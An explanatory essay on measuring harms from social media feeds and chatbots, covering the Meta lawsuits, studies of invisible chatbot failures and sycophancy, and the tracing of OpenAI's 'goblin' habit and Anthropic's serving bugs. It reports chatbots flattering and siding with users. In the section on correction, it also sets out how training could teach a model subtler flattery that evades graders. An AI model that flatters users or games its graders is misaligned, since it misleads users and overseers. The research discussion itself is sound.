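In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. claimed that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. After nine days of deliberation, the jury found on 25 March that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors split 10–2 on questions about the companies' negligence, according to the Daily Journal.

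A case about one person avoids the problem of sample size. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in one woman's harm, based on evidence about her life and the products, so they didn't have to estimate Instagram's average effect on teenagers. For the same reason, their verdict provides little information about other users. It also concerned design features in general, such as infinite scroll, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

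The jurors also had to set aside the content of posts, which was the easiest evidence to understand. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. When Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June, she said that the law does not cover their design choices and, according to The American Bazaar (2026), that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. A disturbing video that any juror would recognise as harmful was therefore of little use to the plaintiff. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), published by the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes Kuhl as finding the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor. Kuhl was judging whether a reasonable jury could reach that conclusion,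 and did not have to reach it herself. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

New Mexico's case against Meta produced a much fuller account of the evidence. The state's attorney general sued in December 2023. The New Mexico Department of Justice has said that the state deliberately targeted Meta's own conduct rather than suing it as a publisher. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and at $5,000 per violation the penalty came to $375 million. The 75,000 figure counts young people who would have stayed off the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks, not children whose mental health suffered.

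Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, then ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (6 August 2026), he found that the platforms had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people.

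In a 2023 survey, high school students in New Mexico who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, adjusted the survey data for other possible causes it recorded and combined them with published studies. He estimated that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. His estimate for disordered eating among middle school pupils was 40%.

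Epidemiologists call such a figure an attributable fraction. If p is the share of young people with heavy exposure, and r is how many times as likely they are to have the symptom, the standard formula is:

attributable fraction = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

Suppose that half of all students are heavy users and that they are 1.36 times as likely to have symptoms. The formula gives 0.18 / 1.18, or about 15%. This is correct only if heavy use causes the entire 36% difference. If half of the difference arises because depressed teenagers spend more time on their phones, r falls to 1.18 and the attributable fraction to about 8%. Ward's adjustments addressed this problem, but they could not account for causes that the survey did not record.

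The wider literature finds weaker links than Ward's percentages might suggest. Hilbert and colleagues put the typical correlation between well-being and the use of social media or other digital technology at about −0.12, so use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in well-being. They don't take this as a reason for inaction, noting that childhood lead exposure has a similarly small correlation with adult IQ and that governments have regulated lead for decades.

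Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified in court that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. Biedscheid found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and the other three experts' approach too restrictive, and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including testimony from doctors and teachers and experiments in which people who gave up or cut down social media became less lonely and depressed.

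He also applied a less demanding standard of causation. Under the jury instruction he followed, something can be a cause even if it works in combination with other causes, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. He accepted that many other things affect young people's mental health and that other companies share the responsibility. Ward's percentages cover social media as a whole. A Pew survey cited in the ruling found that 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. The ruling doesn't separate the harm caused by Instagram's ranking from the harm caused by its notifications or like counts.

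Even setting Ward's percentages aside, Biedscheid thought Meta's design would very probably increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep among teenagers. Meta's internal documents mattered to this conclusion. A 2018 report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". According to an August 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. These documents are strong evidence that Meta knew of a risk, but weaker evidence that its design caused harm, because the 18.3% is the share of teenagers with certain habits, not a comparison with similar teenagers who had a different feed.

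Meta was better placed than anyone else to make that comparison. Arvind Narayanan, who had analysed Twitter's ranking code in 2023, testified for the state that Meta could measure long-term value to users but commonly relied on "very short-term experiments". A test lasting a few weeks can show that a change makes teenagers open the app more often, but it would miss depression that takes a year to develop.

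According to PBS News, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, among other measures. Meta said it would appeal. Thousands of other lawsuits are still open, and most of the cases that have reached or neared trial ended without a ruling on causation. In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every American state and territory. The next two teenagers chosen for test trials in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported in November that the following trial had ended the same way. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) noted that settlements also spare companies the testimony of their executives and the release of internal documents, which keeps that evidence from the public.

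The courts also took time. Biedscheid's judgment came eight years after the internal report on addictive features and nearly three years after the state sued.

### Feed failures that anyone can see

Some failures of recommendation systems are obvious, without an experiment or a trial, to anyone who sees the recommendations and knows who received them. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to accounts that followed minors. According to documents quoted by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, these accounts received recommendations for similar accounts and photographs of teenagers. The documents also reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who try to win children's trust in order to abuse them) were teenagers.

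Yet the public was unlikely to find it, because Instagram showed these recommendations to the adults most likely to want them, who had no reason to complain. Personalisation can hide even a readable failure by showing it to the people least likely to report it. In the formula for how many bad chatbot answers reach the public, s, the share of users who post what they have seen, would be close to zero in this case.

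By contrast, a fault in Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, was noticed quickly. In late February 2025, many users suddenly found graphic videos of violence and death in their feeds and complained publicly. On 27 February, about a day after the complaints spread, Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that had caused Instagram to recommend the videos. The problem was clear without a control group because the videos had reached many people who had not looked for them and were eager to say so. Much the same was true of ChatGPT's flattery two months later.

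## Chatbot failures that a single transcript does not show

People noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days because its worst answers were absurd to anyone who read them. Many chatbot failures never produce such an obviously absurd answer. These failures differ in who could recognise them and how much that person would have to read.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can deduct the cost of a home office from their income tax. If the chatbot explains the rules of the wrong country, the user will probably notice and ask again. If it confidently states a rule that applies only to the self-employed, an employee may thank it and file an incorrect return, although an accountant reading the transcript would see the mistake. Another user describes a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot takes the user's side. No reader could tell from the transcript whether the sister had behaved badly.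 But if the chatbot sides with almost everyone who describes a quarrel, it must often be siding with the person in the wrong, and someone would have to compare many conversations to discover this.

The argument that readable outputs make chatbots easier to steer works well when a chatbot gives the rules of the wrong country. An expert could also spot a false tax rule by reading the answer, but normally no expert sees it. The harm from a chatbot's habit of taking sides is statistical and appears only across many conversations, much like the harms that critics attribute to recommender feeds.

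### Errors that pass without complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users let a chatbot's failures pass. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 of the English conversations, after excluding immediate refusals and chats labelled as adversarial or explicit.

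Three newer models then checked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a user expressing frustration. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, read a short report of these signals and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. It found failures in 62,557 conversations.

| Kind of failure | What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
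|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | Gave no sign that anything was wrong | 49,368 | 79% |

The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops before the user's request is resolved. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Each was more common than visible failure.

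The 79% figure probably overstates how often users are fooled. Some may have noticed that the answer was bad and left without saying so. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the transcript could not show a reaction to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations in which the user wrote more than once, the share of failures without any sign from the user fell to 50%. This figure is fairer for people who had a chance to object, but a company that relied on complaints would still miss half of these failures.

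Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can check the results and are often experts who challenge the chatbot. Potts and Sudhof, who make this point, worry more about subjects in which users seldom object. A fault in legal advice, for example, might therefore go unreported for longer than the faults in Claude Code did.

The models in WildChat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are long out of date. To estimate how much has changed, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations that each had a single user message and had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was present to react to the new answers. The test is therefore good evidence that models have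 improved, but it provides almost none about whether today's users notice the failures that remain.

All these figures depend on the judgment of language models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed on only 6% of cases when both worked from the same reports of signals, but on about 14% when they worked from the conversations themselves. Two models that read the same summary can agree and both be wrong. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also agreed less well on the individual signals, scoring 0.49 for factual errors on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

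Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably judge the WildChat answers because it is far more capable than the models that wrote them. In the test with newer models, it judged its own answers and those of other models from the same period, so it had no such advantage. It may overlook the mistakes it tends to make, so the true failure rate could be above 10%.

### Agreement that looks reasonable each time

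Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a milder form of sycophancy than the answers that had caused the outcry. A chatbot that tells a user "You did what's right for you" makes no factual claim that anyone could check. To find out how common such support is, the researchers put three sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Another model judged whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers then calculated:

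endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

The formula leaves out answers that did neither.

| Questions | Number | Models' average rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, because the researchers chose only such posts |
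| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | 47% | None given |

The study's best-known finding is that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be the average of three differences in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), so it is easy to misread as a relative increase. On general requests for advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people did. In a chart caption, The Decoder reports that the individual models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate of 39%.

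Cheng and colleagues also measured how such answers affect people. In two experiments with a total of 1,605 participants, people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how supportive replies changed these ratings compared with critical ones.

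| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Making the replies warmer or telling participants that a human had written them did not change these judgments. Participants also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. A company that judged chatbot versions by users' approval would therefore prefer the supportive one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

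These effects are much larger than those researchers have found for feeds. Judging by the reported margins of error, the changes in the real-conflict experiment come to roughly 0.6 standard deviations for belief in being right and 0.26 for willingness to repair, compared with 0.12 for the effect of X's algorithm on political attitudes. By the rule of thumb used for feed experiments, researchers could detect even the smaller effect, on willingness to repair, with about 240 people per group, so statistical harm from a chatbot isn't always hard to establish.

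The effects were large partly because the experiments compared two extremes. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, notes that in one experiment the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone without a chatbot would be more likely to confide in a spouse or friend, who might take their side just as readily. The human endorsement rates have a similar weakness, because they come from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Tappin considers the study well designed for comparing more and less sycophantic chatbots, but objects that it can't establish whether people who use chatbots end up worse off than they would have been without them.

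Cheng and colleagues accept that they had no neutral condition. They explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Tappin's objection is strong against the claim that sycophantic chatbots harm society, but it matters less for steering. A maker has to choose between versions of its own chatbot, and it can do so without knowing what the user's friends would have said. Even then, the experiments probably overstate how much correcting a chatbot would achieve, since no company is likely to replace a supportive chatbot with one that condemns its users.

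Whether a chatbot appears to reduce loneliness can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount among those who talked to GPT-3 and those who talked to a stranger. It did not fall in the other two groups.

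### How many users show signs of distress

Some companies have begun to count the conversations that worry them most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users active in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed that month. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* made the same calculation for the first row.

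| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

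OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially and that some users appear in more than one row. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 users correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Counting all the flags would give a rate of 0.16%, when the true rate is 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but does not explain how far its published figures correct for it.

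Even an exact count of users in distress could not establish that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. They may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and some may get help from it. To find out whether the chatbot caused harm, researchers would need a comparison group, as they do for feeds.

The counts are more useful for checking whether a change to the chatbot worked. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide and by about 80% for those about emotional reliance. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in deliberately difficult conversations. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain.

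Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used an automated tool to analyze almost 1.5 million conversations with Claude, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*. About one in 1,300 had the potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and one in 6,000 had the potential to distort their actions. The paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, measures that potential and does not confirm any harm. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which no single conversation could have revealed, and the researchers could not pinpoint why. Users also rated these conversations higher than others, so Anthropic could not have relied on thumbs-down ratings to find them.

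Such statistics can still mislead, as in OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) relays that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures were working, but many of those conversations might have ended anyway. The company could find out by A/B testing the reminder.

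### Does correction teach subtler flattery?

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that a company can instruct a model not to be sycophantic, "but you might instead teach it 'don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious'". That possibility would make even a correction that seemed to work hard to trust.

Suppose flattery earns one point of user approval in training, and a grader deducts two points whenever it detects flattery. The grader detects 95% of blatant flattery and 20% of subtle flattery.

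| Answer | Approval | Average penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blatant flattery | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Subtle flattery | 1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

Training would make blatant flattery rarer and subtle flattery more common, although the company had meant to discourage both. The remaining flattery would be harder to notice, because training would have removed the examples that strangers can recognise.

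So far there is little direct evidence that this has happened. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots often side with users without gushing over them, as we would expect if Adler is right. But a model that nobody had corrected for taking sides would do the same, so the finding fits both explanations.

Later tests give some reason for optimism. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. An outside study involving researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Another, by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to feed possible delusions or to make users unhealthily dependent on it. These results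 count against the most pessimistic version of Adler's point, that correction removes the compliments but leaves the dangerous agreement in place.

Sycophancy tests are not conclusive, because testers can score only the sycophancy that they or their automated graders recognise. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked what such tests would have shown even if OpenAI had run them before the April 2025 update. His warning about what training might do is plausible, though he presented it only as a possibility. Researchers could test it by comparing versions of a model from before and after a correction, measuring both open flattery and the endorsement rate that Cheng and colleagues used. If he is right, open flattery should fall while the endorsement rate stays the same or rises. None of these studies made that comparison.

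### What a company can learn from stored chats

The conversations that companies store contain evidence of both invisible failures and subtle habits. In a proposal for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called on chatbot makers to publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, how often users encountered it, and how well its countermeasures worked.

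Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is feasible because estimating a frequency requires only a small sample. Automated classifiers can do most of the sorting. For example, a classifier can pick out conversations about medicine, and a doctor can then judge whether the advice was wrong.

How small the sample can be depends on how rare the failure is. If a share p of conversations contains it, and a company reads n conversations chosen at random, the margin of error relative to p is:

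relative margin of error = 1.96 × √((1 − p) / (n · p))

The table shows how many conversations a company would need in order to get within 10% of the true figure.

| Share of conversations with the failure | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3,500 |
| 1% | about 38,000 |
| 0.07% | about 550,000 |
| 1 in 6,000 | about 2.3 million |

The number of transcripts needed doesn't depend on how many conversations the chatbot has in total. A team of people could read 3,500 transcripts, but only a machine could read half a million, and its errors would add to the margin in the formula. Calling the sample "small" is therefore accurate for common failures such as wrong answers, but optimistic for the rare ones that attract most concern.

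A chatbot maker can test for a habit like taking the user's side without using real conversations. It can put the same questions to each new version before release and compare the endorsement rates. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a typical model clearly approved or disapproved in about 885 of its answers to the general advice questions. That is enough to detect a change of four or five percentage points between versions, and more questions would detect smaller changes. Feeds have no close equivalent to this test, because what a feed shows depends on each user's history and on what other people have just posted.

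Chat records also contain more evidence about the user than a feed's logs of clicks and viewing times do. People tell a chatbot what they believe, how they feel and sometimes what they are planning. OpenAI could estimate how many users showed signs of suicidal planning because those users had written about it.

### What the transcripts leave out

These advantages belong mainly to the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that outside researchers can see some of the harmful content on social media, because much of it is public, but none of what people see in private chats. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) write in *Online Harms AI Audit* that when a chatbot harms a user, "often no one else learns of it at all". Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the gaps in public knowledge largely on deliberate secrecy by the companies. There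 are also good reasons to keep these chats private. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its own engineers when they were looking for the routing error in 2025.

Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, only partly fill the gap. The people who contributed to them knew that strangers might read their chats, and people who agree to that are probably less likely to discuss suicidal thoughts or a secret affair.

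Outsiders can set up test accounts, but the results are open to dispute. On the day OpenAI published its report on teenagers, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen accounts it had created to test ChatGPT for Teens. According to Geo News, it found that the service often alerted parents late or not at all when these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, but OpenAI has the records that could resolve the disagreement.

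According to Common Sense Media, the only accounts that produced any alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations. Tests on a new account may therefore reveal little about how the service treats an established user. ChatGPT's answers can also depend on an account's history, because its memory feature lets it draw on the user's earlier conversations. Willison (2025) was suspicious of this feature during the flattery episode, and quoted OpenAI's admission that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. If an answer depends on months of earlier chats, another person who enters the same prompt may get a different one, much as two people see different personalised feeds. A reader who has only the latest transcript may also not understand why the chatbot replied as it did.

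The transcript also ends when the user stops typing, so it can contain bad medical advice without showing whether the user followed it. The sister in the quarrel may receive an apology the next morning or never hear from the user again, and the transcript would be the same. Even the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mostly measured participants' stated intentions immediately after a single exchange.

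BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* describes a study at Aarhus University in Denmark that searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbot use. Study co-author Søren Dinesen Østergaard concluded that prolonged use "appears to contribute significantly" to the consolidation of delusions. Medical records can show that a patient became worse, which a company's chat logs usually cannot. But they mention chatbot use only if somebody recorded it, and patients whose delusions are worsening for other reasons may also spend more time talking to a chatbot. To estimate how much the chatbot contributed, researchers would have to follow similar patients who used one less or not at all.

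## Tracing a visible failure to its cause

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote but not why it wrote it. To find the cause, the maker has to search the training data, reward signals, system prompts and servers used to produce the answer. One of the most detailed public accounts of such a search is about OpenAI's models repeatedly mentioning goblins, a mostly harmless habit.

### The goblin inquiry

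OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

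OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, which is still few if the word was rare before. But mentions rose further when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users saw the word in "almost every conversation".

OpenAI then looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for it, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how concentrated the habit was:

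Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the ratio could still have several causes. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, where goblins are common. The system prompt asked for playful language, which might have been enough to produce the mentions. Or OpenAI might have taught the model the habit while training it to be nerdy.

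To test the last possibility, OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Because the tasks were the same, users' interests could not explain a difference in score. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

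That percentage is the share of datasets in which the signal favoured creature words, so it doesn't measure how strongly the signal favoured them. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would have favoured creature words only about 1.3% of the time, and chance would be even less likely to explain the same percentage across more datasets. The preference was therefore probably real, but it could have been small. If each round of training made creature metaphors 10% more common, they would be about ten times as common after 24 rounds.

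OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward had never applied. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per 1,000 answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it, both would have quadrupled. The habit would have spread, even though it remained 100 times as common in Nerdy answers. OpenAI said the evidence "suggests" that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

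The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Companies reuse some of a model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, and a new model can learn to mention goblins from them even if no reward signal still favours such answers. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These examples fit the explanation, though OpenAI doesn't say how many came from the Nerdy training.

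OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin mentions. It had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers had dropped as a result. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the personality's system prompt alone was not responsible. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the new model in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

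The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one. If those figures are right, they are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal rises OpenAI saw during training, unless OpenAI measured a different model or training stage. The habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI allows for this, and Gizmodo writes that some users had noticed it for at least a year. OpenAI has a strong case that the Nerdy reward made goblins much more common, but a weaker one about how the habit began.

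About four months passed between the first count and the link to the Nerdy personality, whereas users had recognised GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend.

### Why a word is easier to trace than a judgement

Each step of the inquiry depended on checking whether a text contained the word "goblin", which a simple program can do. OpenAI could therefore count the word in millions of conversations, sort training answers by it and search the fine-tuning data for it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting phrases measures only surface language. To measure sycophancy, someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Even the creature words required some judgement, because most uses of "frog" in OpenAI's data turned out to be legitimate.

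Suppose a reward signal had instead made ChatGPT more likely to take the user's side in a quarrel, raising the rate from 50% of answers to 55%. OpenAI would need a person or a model to grade each answer. If the grader is wrong about one answer in five, at random, the measured rate rises only from 50% to 53%. By the same rule of thumb as for feed experiments, detecting this smaller difference takes about 4,400 answers from each version, compared with 1,600 for a perfect grader, and a company can afford to grade that many.

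A grader whose errors depend on tone is a bigger problem. If it tends to mistake warmth for agreement, and the new version of the chatbot is warmer, its grades will show the chatbot taking the user's side more often even though that rate hasn't changed. The company would then look for the cause of a change that didn't happen.

Companies do measure such qualities. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated tests on each of two models and scored them for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. Such averages can show that a new model flatters less, but not which change in training caused the improvement. To find the cause, Anthropic would have to do what OpenAI did with goblins and apply the grader to training answers, reward signals and fine-tuning data.

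Outsiders can try to trace a visible failure to its cause only in models whose makers publish how they trained them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows sycophancy from pretraining to post-training in OLMo-3, one such family of models.

A case from September 2026 shows how much a countable symptom can help. The Chinese company Xiaomi released its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September, and the model sometimes made the same tool call (a request to another program) more than once in a single response. Xiaomi counted a repetition only if the tool's name and the details of the request were identical. The count missed nearly identical requests, but it gave engineers a definite number to reduce. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced the model with a less repetitive version on 25 September and published a diagnosis two days later.

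### When several changes act together

OpenAI never publicly traced GPT-4o's flattery to a single reward signal. Its early assessment, published four days after it began the rollback, blamed several changes acting together. OpenAI had therefore reversed the update before it could say with confidence what caused the flattery.

Testing each change separately can miss a fault that the changes cause only in combination. The table gives invented rates of flattery for an update like this one.

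| Version | Answers that flatter the user |
|---|---|
| Old model | 10% |
| With the feedback signal only | 12% |
| With the memory changes only | 11% |
| With the fresher data only | 11% |
| With all three | 30% |

The separate tests show increases of two, one and one percentage points, so a team that added them up would expect 14%. The other 16 points come from the changes acting together. To find out which combination matters, the team would also have to train a version with each pair of changes. There are 2ᵏ possible versions for k changes, or 8 for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Each new version needs its own post-training and evaluation.

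OpenAI was exposed to this problem because it routinely tested small adjustments separately before combining them. Its A/B test covered only the finished update, so even if it had measured flattery, it could have shown only that the update as a whole was at fault.

The signal based on users' thumbs up and down is a plausible cause, but OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that removed only that signal. Its account of the goblins is better supported because it compared the scores that one identified signal gave to different answers to the same tasks.

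### Faults outside the model

Visible failures can have causes other than training. Besides the routing error and the stray characters, Anthropic's September 2025 report describes a third fault, in how Claude selects words, which began on 25 or 26 August (the report gives both dates). All three faults were in the software and servers that run Claude, and they overlapped for about ten days.

On 29 August engineers changed how they distributed requests among servers, and this sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to such a routine change. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server, although the error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4.

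The user figure is so much higher because people send many messages. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sends 44 has a 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.30

The errors came in clusters because, once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. As a result, some people received a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted one another.

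The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of probable ones. In December 2024 engineers discovered that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in which a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens occasionally gave completely wrong results.

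This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran before or after, and on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too, as a precaution.

On 12 September, Anthropic stated in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. The routing error had begun more than five weeks earlier.

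Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, when three product changes looked like one vague decline. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the fault that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that employees were using different builds of the program from customers.

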